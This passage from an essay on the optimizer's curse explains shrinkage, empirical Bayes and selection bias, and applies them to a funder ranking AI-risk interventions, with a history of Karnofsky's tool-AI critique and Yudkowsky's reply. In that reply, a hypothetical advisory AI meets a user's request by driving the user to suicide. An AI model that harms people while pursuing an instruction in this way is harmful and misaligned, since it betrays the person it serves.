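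In July 2026 Gelman wrote in *The optimizer's curse* that the 2007 paper had only three citations, perhaps because of its dry title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". He thought Smith and Winkler's paper was better because it made a stronger case for the problem's importance, but that each paper covered a lot that the other didn't. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while Gelman and colleagues studied many choices between two options.

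With enough estimates, an analyst doesn't even have to assume a shape for the prior. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists use Tweedie's formula, which applies to estimates with normal errors. If z is an estimate divided by its standard error and p(z) is the density of such estimates, then

posterior mean = z + the slope of log p(z)

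If estimates quickly become rarer as they get higher, the slope is steeply negative and the correction is large. A long tail flattens the slope, so the correction for extreme estimates is small. The method needs many estimates because the analyst has to measure the slope in the tail, where estimates are sparse. A genetic study can supply enough of them because it estimates the effects of a very large number of variants at once.

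Lists of charitable interventions are much shorter. *On Priors* tried to estimate a prior from a set of health interventions whose costs ranged from about $1 to $10,000 per year of healthy life saved. The costs looked roughly log-normal, but the list was small, covered only global health, and included only interventions that had attracted enough attention to be evaluated. The estimates might also have been inaccurate, in which case their spread would exaggerate the differences in true value.

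### Tests on online experiments

Internet companies have the data that these methods need. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment lets the company calculate the standard error of each estimate, and large companies run thousands of tests.

Mudd and colleagues developed Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage for tests at Meta. The method starts with an overall prior variance, τ, learned from past experiments, and adjusts it for each new experiment. With a prior mean of zero, the adjusted prior variance is (V² + τ)/4, so a more extreme estimate gets a wider prior and is shrunk by a smaller proportion. The table shows the results when τ and the error variance are both one.

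| Raw estimate | Same prior for every experiment | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

In simulations with 10,000 experiments and a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage had no bias among the experiments that passed the threshold, as the theory predicts. It did worse when the prior was wrong. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it was less accurate than the raw estimates because it shrank the real successes too much. The hybrid method was more accurate than the raw estimates in all these cases, but less accurate than ordinary shrinkage when the latter's prior was right or nearly right.

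The simulations also covered hidden selection, in which a company launches a change only if it does well on two measures but then analyses just one. When the two measures were strongly correlated, the ordinary method shrank the estimates too much. The hybrid method was less biased but still had a higher mean squared error.

Mudd and colleagues also used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Each had about 940 experimental units, which could be groups of users or advertisers. The table gives the average absolute difference between each estimate and the result of the repeat experiment, multiplied by 1,000.

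| Method | Average error | Change from raw estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | – |
| Same prior for every experiment | 1.121 | −12% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | −21% |

The repeat experiments also had errors, so even a perfect method would have shown some error. Shrinkage improved the estimates but did not make the uncertainty intervals more reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) reported that 90% intervals contained the result 92% of the time for the raw estimates and 91% of the time for both kinds of shrinkage.

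The hybrid method shrinks extreme estimates very little. This makes sense for A/B tests, where the errors are close to normal and the company knows their size, but it could be dangerous for an estimate built from guesses. In the earlier example, where a wrong unit adds 100 to an estimate, the hybrid method would leave that estimate almost unchanged.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares several corrections and finds that the best one depends on what the decision maker wants to know. It distinguishes expected disappointment from regret, which is the true value lost by not choosing the best option. A method can predict the value of the chosen option well and still make the choice worse.

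Sample splitting brings the expected disappointment to zero without a prior. The analyst uses half of the data to choose an option and the other half, whose errors are independent, to estimate its value. But the choice then rests on only half of the data. Suppose 100 people try two versions of a product that truly differ by half a standard deviation of individual outcomes. Berman and colleagues' formula gives a chance of choosing the worse version of about 0.6% with all the data and 3.9% with half. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost accuracy by swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

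Berman and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of sample size and effect size. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the raw estimate was best because there was little bias to correct. Choosing the highest raw estimate also gave the lowest regret throughout.

They then matched the simulation to data from Optimizely, a platform for A/B tests, where 82% of the product variations had no effect. Each simulated test had 5,700 visitors and between two and ten versions. Cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few versions, but empirical Bayes compared more favorably as the number grew. Empirical Bayes had the lowest mean squared error with few versions, but bootstrap corrections had lower error than empirical Bayes when there were more.

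These results are consistent with the proof that shrinkage leads to choices at least as good as those based on raw estimates. The proof assumes a correct prior, while empirical Bayes estimates one. When a test has only two versions, the estimate of how widely the true values vary rests on a single difference. The versions in each test also had samples of about the same size, so their estimates were about equally reliable and shrinkage was unlikely to change their order.

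Sample splitting, cross-fitting and the bootstrap all need the individual observations behind each estimate, and a funder whose estimate is the product of five guesses has none. Shrinkage needs only the estimate, its error variance and a prior, but for AI risk interventions the funder would have to get the error variance and the prior from somewhere other than past results.

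## When does shrinkage change which intervention ranks first?

If the errors are normal, shrinkage changes the ranking only when some estimates are more reliable than others or when different priors apply to different interventions. Otherwise, a funder who shrinks every estimate will expect less from the top intervention but still choose it.

### Disappointment and wrong choices

A funder can expect too much from the chosen intervention, and can also choose the wrong one. Berman and colleagues connect the two harms with an identity:

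estimate of chosen − true value of chosen
= (estimate of chosen − true value of best)
\+ (true value of best − true value of chosen)

The first line is the disappointment and the last is the regret.

In titotal's example with 30 interventions and an error standard deviation of 50 lives, the highest estimate averages 228.4 lives saved per million dollars. The intervention chosen on that basis truly saves 182.7 on average, which is 45.7 fewer than estimated. The best intervention saves 204.3 on average, so 21.6 of those 45.7 lives are regret, the loss from not choosing the best intervention. The other 24.1 are the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best intervention's true value.

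Shrinkage removes the disappointment, but the funder still picks the same intervention, so the regret remains 21.6 lives. Only better estimates would reduce it. Shrinkage can prevent a wrong choice only when the funder's information already favours an intervention other than the one with the highest estimate.

### When the order stays the same

If all the interventions share a prior and their estimates are equally reliable, the shrinkage formula gives every estimate the same weight w. If one intervention's estimate is ten units higher than another's, its posterior mean will be 10w units higher. Shrinkage therefore moves every estimate toward the prior mean without changing the ranking.

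In *How much do you believe your results?* (2023), Eric Neyman gives an example with 2,000 interventions, each tested in a randomised trial. The true values and the errors both have a variance of one, so the right correction is to halve every result. The highest result would average about 4.9 and that intervention's true value would average about 2.4, but it would still be the best choice.

In the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a commenter objected that the curse "does not change the ordering of options" and matters only when a funder compares better-understood projects with worse-understood ones. The author replied that poorly understood projects also differ from one another, and that funders only partly know how well grounded each project is.

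The objection holds for normal errors with equal variance, whatever the shape of the prior, but it can fail if the errors have long tails. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, study firms whose performance is the sum of skill and luck. Half of the firms have a skill of one and half have a skill of zero. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, a firm with a performance of 2 has an 82% chance of being skilled, and a firm with a performance of 10 is almost certain to be. If luck follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has very long tails, the chance is 71% at a performance of 2 and only 55% at 10. The firm with the higher performance is then less likely to be skilled, even though every firm has the same prior and the same distribution of luck.

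Repeated selection doesn't solve this problem if the luck persists. In one simulation, Denrell and colleagues removed the worst 10% of 50 firms in every round and replaced them with new ones. When each firm kept the luck it started with and luck had long tails, firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When every firm drew new luck in each round, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising. This gives funders another reason to review a shortlist with fresh evidence.

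### When some estimates are rougher than others

In this invented example, an analyst estimates the value of three interventions: a rule that requires AI companies to report incidents, a research programme on interpretability (working out how AI systems compute their answers), and a campaign for an international treaty. Values are in thousandths of a percentage point of risk reduction per million dollars. The prior mean is 1 for all three. The last three columns give the posterior means under priors of different widths.

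| Intervention | Estimate | Error s.d. | Prior s.d. 2 | Prior s.d. 6 | Prior s.d. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Interpretability programme | 6 | 2 | **3.5** | **5.5** | 5.8 |
| Treaty campaign | 12 | 8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | **7.7** |

The campaign has by far the highest estimate, but it ranks last under the narrowest prior. Its estimate gets a weight of 4/(4 + 64), or about 6%, compared with 50% for the programme and 80% for the rule. Under the widest prior its weight is 61%, which is enough to put it first.

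The prior standard deviation at which two interventions tie comes from setting their posterior means equal. For the programme and the campaign, whose estimates are 5 and 11 units above the prior mean, the prior variance T must satisfy

5T / (T + 4) = 11T / (T + 64)

This gives T = 46, a prior standard deviation of about 6.8. The campaign ranks first if the standard deviation is above about 6.8, the programme if it is between about 1.9 and 6.8, and the rule if it is below about 1.9. Funders who accept all the analyst's figures but hold different priors could therefore fund different interventions.

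The prior mean can change the ranking too. With a prior standard deviation of 2 and a prior mean of 0.5 instead of 1, the rule would rank just above the programme, because the programme's estimate is less precise and so depends more on the prior.

A funder loses about the same amount by setting the prior's standard deviation too high as by setting it too low, but is disappointed only when it is too high. Suppose the right standard deviation is 2 and the funder uses 10. They choose the campaign, expect 7.7 units and get 1.6 on average, when the programme would have given them 3.5. If the right standard deviation is 10 and the funder uses 2, they choose the programme, expect 3.5 and get 5.8 on average, when the campaign would have given them 7.7. Each mistake loses about 1.9 units, but the second funder gets more than they expected, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake.

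A funder who is unsure about the prior could average over several. In the forum discussion, one commenter asked how to act when several priors seem equally reasonable but favour different actions, and another answered that the funder's actual prior is then some aggregate of them. Suppose a funder starts with equal credence in prior standard deviations of 2, 6 and 10. The estimates for the three interventions are some evidence about which prior is right, and by Bayes' rule they change the credences to 33%, 45% and 22%. The posterior means are then 3.8 for the rule, 4.9 for the programme and 4.5 for the campaign, so the programme ranks first. The campaign would rank first if the funder had started with more than about 51% credence in the widest prior and divided the rest equally. The ranking therefore still depends on a judgement about how common excellent interventions are.

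Knowing the size of the errors doesn't remove that judgement. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) considers how to choose among options when the standard deviation of each error is known but the distribution of true values is not. Another forum commenter suggested a simple approach, which is to penalise options with wider confidence intervals. Suppose a funder subtracts a fixed multiple of the error's standard deviation from each estimate. The campaign stays first if the multiple is below one, the programme leads if it is between one and two, and the rule leads if it is higher. The funder no longer has to choose a prior but does have to choose the multiple, which matters just as much.

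The same reversals occur when an estimate is the product of several guesses. In the earlier log-normal example, an analyst multiplied five guesses to get an estimate of 0.01 percentage points per million dollars, and the posterior mean was 0.00037. Suppose a second intervention has an estimate of only 0.001, but just one of the guesses behind it is uncertain, again by a factor of about three. Its estimate gets a weight of one half instead of one sixth, and its posterior mean is 0.00044, so it ranks first even though its estimate is ten times lower. If one standard deviation of the prior were a factor of ten instead of three, the first intervention would rank first, with a posterior mean of 0.0034 compared with 0.0011 for the second.

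A funder who ignores these differences and ranks by raw estimates will mostly pick from whichever group has the least precise estimates. Suppose ten well-studied interventions are each worth 1 unit and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while ten speculative ones are worth nothing and have errors with a standard deviation of 5. A speculative intervention will have the highest estimate about 97% of the time. One of the forum commenters worried about such comparisons between causes, since the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

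### When nobody knows which estimates are rough

Shrinkage requires the funder to know how reliable each estimate is. In a 2012 *PNAS* paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu studied what happens when an evaluator sees only the results. They simulated agents who varied in skill, most of whom were close to average. In one model, each success or failure makes another of the same kind more likely. In the other, random noise affects each agent's performance.

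When these influences were strong, the most successful agents were less skilled, on average, than those who had done fairly well. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains why. Moderately skilled agents are much more common than extremely skilled ones, so the lucky ones can make up most of the top group. Luck can also do little to improve the results of agents who would have done very well without it.

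Shrinkage can change which intervention ranks first when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the estimates are good, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and half are rough, with an error standard deviation of 3.

| Estimate | Chance that it is a good one | Posterior mean if the funder can't tell | Posterior mean if known to be good | Posterior mean if known to be rough |
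|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.43 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

A funder who can't tell good estimates from rough ones should prefer an intervention estimated at 2 to one estimated at 4. Good estimates almost never reach 4, so an estimate that high is almost certainly rough and is weak evidence of the true value.

If the funder knows which estimates are good and which are rough, this reversal disappears. Within each group, a higher estimate is always better. The funder may still reject the highest estimate on the list because they know it is rough, and they will choose better as a result. For example, an intervention with a good estimate of 1 beats one with a rough estimate of 4.

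A forum commenter who brought up the 2012 paper wondered whether its result depends on the evaluator not knowing which results are reliable. It does when the result comes from differences in reliability. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) explains the earlier finding by noting that an extreme outcome suggests past success made further success more likely. An evaluator who already knew how strong this effect was for each agent wouldn't need to infer it from the outcome. Long-tailed errors are an exception, because they can reverse the order even when the evaluator knows their exact distribution. The two cases are closely related, since mixing normal errors of many different sizes produces a distribution with a longer tail.

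Some data on people fit the 2012 models. Oikofuge describes a 2023 study in which Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the earnings of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. Average scores rose with earnings through the middle of the range, levelled off above about €60,000 a year and dipped slightly at the very top. Luck could explain the plateau, but so could qualities the test didn't measure, such as motivation and social skills.

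An experiment on music downloads gives stronger evidence because it rules out changes in quality. Denrell, Liu and Maslach found that, among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were better than those that started out popular. They also give a model in which early success brings resources that help even weak agents succeed again. In one example, half of all agents are strong, and in the first round strong agents succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 40%. After a success, these rates rise to 70% and 59.5%. After a failure, they fall to 50% and 5%. An agent who fails and then succeeds has an 87% chance of being strong, compared with 64% for one who succeeds twice. A funder who compares research groups by their records could likewise wrongly favor those with more successes if early grants helped some groups win later ones.

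The reliability of an estimate may also depend on the people seeking funding. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) analyses a game in which an agent knows their own quality and can change how noisy the evidence about it is. In equilibrium, the evaluator keeps the agent only if the signal falls within an intermediate range, and treats extremely good signals with suspicion. A weak proposal has little chance of passing an accurate evaluation, so its advocates may prefer a noisier one.

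### Different priors for different kinds of intervention

Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two interventions even when their estimates are equally reliable, if the interventions belong to groups with different priors. Suppose an analyst estimates a research project at 6 and a law at 5, and gives each estimate the same weight as its prior mean. With a shared prior mean of 1.5, the posterior means are 3.75 for the project and 3.25 for the law. But if past research projects have averaged 0 and past laws have averaged 3, and the analyst uses those averages as the prior means, the posterior means are 3 for the project and 4 for the law.

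Using separate priors is right if the groups really differ. But every intervention belongs to many groups, and a funder could use any of them as the reference class, the set of past cases on which the prior is based. The treaty campaign is an advocacy campaign, an attempt at international regulation and a project to reduce AI risk. Suppose that advocacy campaigns have a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, while treaties on dangerous technologies have a prior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The campaign's posterior mean is 1.2 with the first prior and 9.3 with the second. If the programme's posterior mean stays between 3.5 and 5.8, whether the campaign or the programme gets the money depends on which group the funder chooses for the campaign.

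The freedom to choose the group makes shrinkage easy to abuse. Without changing the original estimates, an advocate who has seen them can look for a group in which a favoured intervention does well, such as treaties that succeeded, and an opponent can look for one in which it does badly. Choosing the group with the most favourable result also means selecting among uncertain estimates again, which brings back the overestimate that shrinkage was meant to remove.

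Learning the priors from the estimates can hide inflation that the estimates share. Suppose that three speculative proposals have estimates of 9, 10 and 11, all inflated by the same optimistic assumption. If the analyst treats them as a separate group, the estimates shrink toward their own average of 10, and the middle one doesn't move. If the analyst treats them as part of a longer list that averages 2, and gives each estimate a weight of 0.2, the estimate of 10 falls to 3.6. The separate group is right if such proposals are five times as good as the list's average, but the analyst can't tell that from the estimates alone.

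Giving a poorly understood group a wide prior can lead to choices that are worse than chance. A forum commenter illustrated this with someone who has nine coins and wants the one most likely to land heads. They know which coin is best, and that it lands heads 70% of the time. The other eight are fair, but the chooser doesn't know this and considers every possible bias equally likely. They flip each coin twice. Any unfamiliar coin that lands heads both times gets a posterior mean of 75%, so it outranks the 70% coin. At least one of the eight will do this about 90% of the time, so the chooser picks the best coin only about 10% of the time, compared with 11% if they picked at random.

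Another commenter replied that the prior was at fault, and that someone who expected ordinary coins to be fair would not make this mistake. That is correct, but people can form that prior because they have seen many coins. A funder considering a new kind of AI risk intervention has no comparable experience for judging how wide the prior should be.

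## Can the top-ranked intervention be harmful?

An intervention against AI risk has a negative true value if it makes a catastrophe more likely. For example, a badly drafted law might push AI development to countries with weaker rules. A harmful intervention can still get the highest estimate on a funder's list, and this happens more often when the estimates are rough.

### The probability of harm

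Suppose a funder's prior for each intervention has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit of risk reduction, so that half of all interventions do harm. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of three units. The highest of ten such estimates averages about 4.9, so an estimate of 5 is typical for the top-ranked intervention.

The shrinkage formula gives this estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the posterior mean is 0.5. The posterior variance is 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.95. Zero is 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 standard deviations below the posterior mean, so the intervention has about a 30% chance of being harmful. A funder who ignored the prior would put the chance at 5%, because zero is 1.67 error standard deviations below 5.

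The funder should still prefer this intervention to doing nothing. If it is harmful, it does 0.6 units of harm on average, and if it is helpful, it does 0.97 units of good. A funder who backed 100 interventions like this one would expect about 30 to do harm, but would still expect a net gain of 50 units. If a perfect test could identify the harmful ones in advance, the funder could skip them and the expected gain would rise to 68 units.

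The next table shows how the chance of harm depends on the size of the errors. Every row uses the same estimate, which is the average value of the highest estimate among ten interventions.

| Error s.d. | Highest estimate | Posterior mean | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 6% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 15.5 | 0.2 | 44% |

As the errors grow, the chance that the top-ranked intervention is harmful approaches 50%. Considering more interventions lowers that chance slightly. With 1,000 interventions and an error standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate averages about 10, and an intervention with that estimate has a 14% chance of being harmful.

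### When the expected value is negative

In the normal model, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean, so shrinkage toward a prior mean of zero or higher can reduce a positive estimate to almost nothing but can't make it negative. A funder might still reject the top-ranked intervention because the money would do more good elsewhere. But to reject it as harmful, they need either a negative prior mean or specific evidence that it does harm.

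If the prior mean in the example is −1 instead of zero, the posterior mean is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4. The chance of harm rises to 66%, and doing nothing is better than funding the top-ranked intervention.

With that prior, the intervention would be worth funding only if its estimate were above 9. In general, if the prior mean is −m, the estimate must exceed m × S/T, where S is the error variance and T is the prior variance. The highest of ten estimates would average only 3.9, and the funder would need a list of about 1,000 interventions for the highest to average just over 9. So when estimates are this rough, few interventions would qualify even if the funder were only mildly pessimistic about the typical one. If the errors had a standard deviation of one, an estimate above 1 would be enough.

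Shrinkage also cannot turn a positive estimate negative under any other prior that is symmetric around zero, as long as the errors are normal. A positive estimate makes a benefit of any given size more likely than a harm of the same size, so the posterior mean is positive.

With a lopsided prior, however, an intervention can have a positive estimate and still be harmful in expectation. Suppose that 99% of interventions do one unit of harm and 1% do 99 units of good, so the prior mean is zero. An estimate of 5 with an error standard deviation of 3 makes a true value of 99 extremely unlikely, so the intervention is almost certainly harmful and its posterior mean is −1. A funder who believes that a few great successes make up for many small harms should therefore be wary of an estimate that is only moderately good.

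### How selection favours omitted harms

So far, we have assumed that errors are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. But an analyst can also miss a harmful side effect. The intervention then looks better than it would if the analyst had counted the harm, and is more likely to rank first.

Suppose that 30 interventions each do one unit of good directly and two units of harm through a side effect, for a true value of −1. Analysts count the side effect in 27 cases and miss it in three. Each estimate also has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. About 83% of the time, the highest estimate is one of the three that omit the side effect. The highest estimate is close to 2 on average, but the funder who relies on it pays for an intervention that does one unit of net harm.

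Analysts also miss good side effects, and across the whole list these might balance the missed harms. Among the funded interventions, missed harms outweigh missed benefits, because an intervention whose benefits the analyst missed gets a low estimate and probably no money.

Subtracting the average omitted harm from every estimate doesn't solve the problem. In the example, that average is only 0.2 units, but the estimate for the top-ranked intervention usually omits the full two units. A funder would do better to check the few highest-ranked interventions again for harms.

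### A company founded to make AI safer

People worried about AI risk helped start or fund some of the companies that now build the most advanced AI systems. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky mentioned that Elon Musk was putting time and significant funding into OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and its efforts to reduce the risks. An analyst estimating the value of such a company might count its safety research and its influence on the rest of the industry, but leave out how its other work affects the speed of AI progress.

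The case that such a company does harm is that it has to build powerful systems to stay influential. Building them attracts investment, shows competitors what is possible and pressures them to move faster. Everyone then has less time to learn how to control the systems.

Defenders of these companies reply that the researchers there would otherwise have worked for large technology firms that cared less about safety. On this view, the same systems would have arrived at about the same time, and the industry would have had a weaker safety culture. Some safety research also requires access to the most advanced systems, so a company without that access could do less of it.

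Nobody can observe what would have happened without the company, so both effects are uncertain. Suppose that, after taking all the evidence into account, a funder thinks the company lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points through its safety work and raises it by 0.2 points through faster progress. If each figure has a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the two are independent, the expected net benefit is 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and the chance that the company does harm is 36%. A funder who left out the effect on progress would expect a benefit three times as large and put the chance of harm at 7%.

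### Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute

The worry that a charity could increase the risk it works on came up early in discussions of AI risk. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Paul Crowley asked how a charity that helps people alive today could match one that reduces existential risk even slightly. Ian Turner replied that this requires confidence that the second charity is effective, and asked what would happen if it ended life instead. Crowley answered that a donor doesn't need confidence, only a non-negligible expected reduction in risk. The normal model supports Crowley's answer, since an intervention with a 30% chance of doing harm can still be worth funding. But Karnofsky, who joined the discussion, doubted that any proposal he had heard met even that condition.

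Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend one of these charities. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected that someone would eventually build an AI system far more intelligent than people, and that it would reshape the world to suit its goals. The institute wanted to develop a theory of how to give such a system goals that are good for humanity, a property it called "Friendliness".

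Karnofsky made three main objections:

- A system built according to the theory would still be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the system might have a flawed model of the world. He thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct them along the way.
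- The institute had neglected a safer design. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, and a system that carries out its own plans an agent. He thought that advanced AI could work as a tool, and that the institute was encouraging people to build agents.
- The theory would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He put the chance of this above 90%, because the world and its technology might change completely before anyone could use the theory.

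He concluded that the institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of human extinction, but that if it did, it would increase the risk. Donors who cared about the institute's mission would probably advance it more by withholding their money. He still thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause in general.

This is a case of specific evidence of harm. Karnofsky's 2011 argument for shrinking rough estimates toward a skeptical prior could make the institute's work look almost worthless but, with a prior mean of zero, not harmful. The 2012 argument could make it look harmful, because if an intervention's effect would be harmful on average when it has one, its expected value is negative even if it has a 95% chance of doing nothing.

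Karnofsky's conclusion that the work was harmful depended on the distinction between tools and agents. As he acknowledged, the dangers of a "Friendly" system show only that the theory could reduce risk by a limited amount, which is still a benefit. The theory's likely irrelevance moves its expected value toward zero, whether that value is positive or negative. He therefore also needed to show that tools are safer than agents and that the institute was steering people away from tools.

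Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. The article became the most upvoted ever on the forum Less Wrong, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered the point about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), arguing that a system which only makes suggestions also has hidden dangers. To give good advice, it has to predict how the user will react, and it may find a bad way to meet its instructions. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that the user will soon die of it. The user despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

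Asking people to check the suggestions might not help much. A system could propose a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a cure for cancer, and people might be unable to verify this without trusting the system. Yudkowsky also pointed out in his reply that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds.

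If a tool and an agent pose similar problems, making either one safe requires much the same skills. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's position to the idea that someone who improves sales for an orange company couldn't do the same for a banana company. On Yudkowsky's view, the institute's expertise would lower the risk from both designs, and its work would have positive expected value even if tools turned out to be the better choice.

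Karnofsky later lost much of his confidence in the distinction. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he explained that he had seen no AI researchers make the same argument, even when they criticised the case for AI risk. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and thought this method might make agents much easier to build than tools. He still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

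A specific argument for harm is therefore as uncertain as a specific argument for benefit. A funder who accepts an argument for harm too quickly can mistake a useful intervention for a harmful one and reject it.

### When the sign depends on a worldview

By 2016, Karnofsky had made AI risk a major priority for his foundation, the Open Philanthropy Project, but he warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. Publicity about the risks could lead to exaggerated media coverage and premature regulation, and could make AI researchers hostile to the subject. Karnofsky also worried that people funded to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention to it, which could also lead to premature regulation.

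He thought regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it might slow the development of useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. Someone who thought AI development was already too fast could count the same slowdown as a benefit. Two analysts could therefore agree about what a campaign would achieve but disagree about whether it would be beneficial or harmful.

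The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a broader argument of this kind. It predicts that AI will develop much as earlier technologies did. If that is right, it argues, drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. It recommends making society more resilient instead.

Suppose that strict limits on who may develop advanced AI would do four units of good if superintelligence is hard to control, and two units of harm if AI is a normal technology. The limits have a positive expected value only if the chance that superintelligence is hard to control is above one third. An analyst who assumes it is hard to control will estimate their value at 4, and one who assumes AI is a normal technology will estimate it at −2.

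If every intervention on a funder's list depends on the same mistaken assumption, comparing them with each other won't reveal the mistake, and even the top-ranked one may be worse than doing nothing. The funder also has to compare the top-ranked intervention with doing nothing.

### The other heavy tail

A few large harms can outweigh many benefits. *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) develops this point in response to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. The paper argues that much of the movement's appeal depends on the idea that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. In statistical terms, the distribution of true values has a heavy right tail. The paper argues that the reasons for believing in this tail also support a heavy left tail, made up of interventions that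 do enormous harm.

Some of these reasons are familiar from the case for the right tail, such as examples of extreme results. There are well-known cases of people doing enormous good, but also of people doing enormous harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea add three arguments of their own:

- The value of an intervention usually depends on many factors multiplied together, which tends to produce a distribution with a long tail.
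- A project can crowd out a better one. If a less competent group takes on an important problem, a more competent group may decide not to, and the loss could be as large as the success would have been.
- Before anyone has studied an intervention, its possible effects range over many orders of magnitude.

If the value of interventions has a heavy left tail, a class of them can be harmful on average even though almost every one is beneficial. Suppose 99 campaigns each do one unit of good and one does 200 units of harm. The average campaign then does about one unit of harm. This contradicts a suggestion by William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, that the value of a class is close to the value of its best member. Some of the most valuable interventions may therefore consist of stopping other people's harmful ones.

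The argument from multiplication shows that harms will vary widely in size if they occur, but not how often they will occur, because multiplying positive factors can produce a huge number but never a negative one. Crowding out can cause large harms, but these may be less likely than success. If a project has a 10% chance of achieving its goal and a 3% chance of preventing someone else from achieving it, the project still has a positive expected value.

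A critic could also object that most failed projects do nothing, because changing the world is hard in either direction. That may be true of most charities, but small groups of committed people have sometimes changed the world for the worse, and people working on a problem that could end in human extinction have more opportunity than most to do so.

For a funder considering a top-ranked intervention, the shape of the left tail may matter less than whether the estimate would reveal a disaster. Suppose that 99% of interventions do one unit of good and 1% do 199 units of harm, so that the average value is −1. If the estimate measures the whole true value, with an error standard deviation of 3, an estimate of 5 practically rules out a disaster, and the posterior mean is about 1. If the analyst estimated only the intended benefits, the estimate would be the same whether or not the intervention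 would cause a disaster, so the chance of disaster would still be 1% and the expected value would still be −1.

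## Why did Karnofsky reject explicit expected-value estimates?

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011), Karnofsky argued that people who rank charities by rough expected-value calculations are often making a fundamental mistake. His argument applied to anyone who justified work on AI risk by multiplying a small probability of success by enormous stakes, though it was not mainly about AI.

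### The approach he opposed

Karnofsky called the approach explicit expected value, or EEV. It usually takes this form:

1. An analyst multiplies several rough figures and estimates that each dollar spent on a programme does V units of good.
2. The estimate is very unreliable, but it seems as likely to be too low as too high.
3. The programme's expected value per dollar is therefore V.
4. Even if the charity that runs the programme wastes 75% of its money, its expected value is 0.25V, which is still excellent.

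The mistake is in step 3. As in the earlier example with 1,000 proposals, errors can average out to zero for every true value, yet most of the high estimates can still be too high. EEV ranks options by their estimates alone, so a wild guess counts as much as a careful measurement.

One group Karnofsky criticized was Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities. In 2010 its co-founder Will Crouch, now known as William MacAskill, defended a charity called Deworm the World, which spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes in Kenya and India. A published estimate of the cost of deworming was $3.40 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is roughly a year of healthy life. Even if the charity wasted the other 26% of its money, the cost would rise only to $4.60, still slightly below the lowest estimate for a standard tuberculosis treatment. Crouch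 concluded that donors didn't need to know what the 26% achieved.

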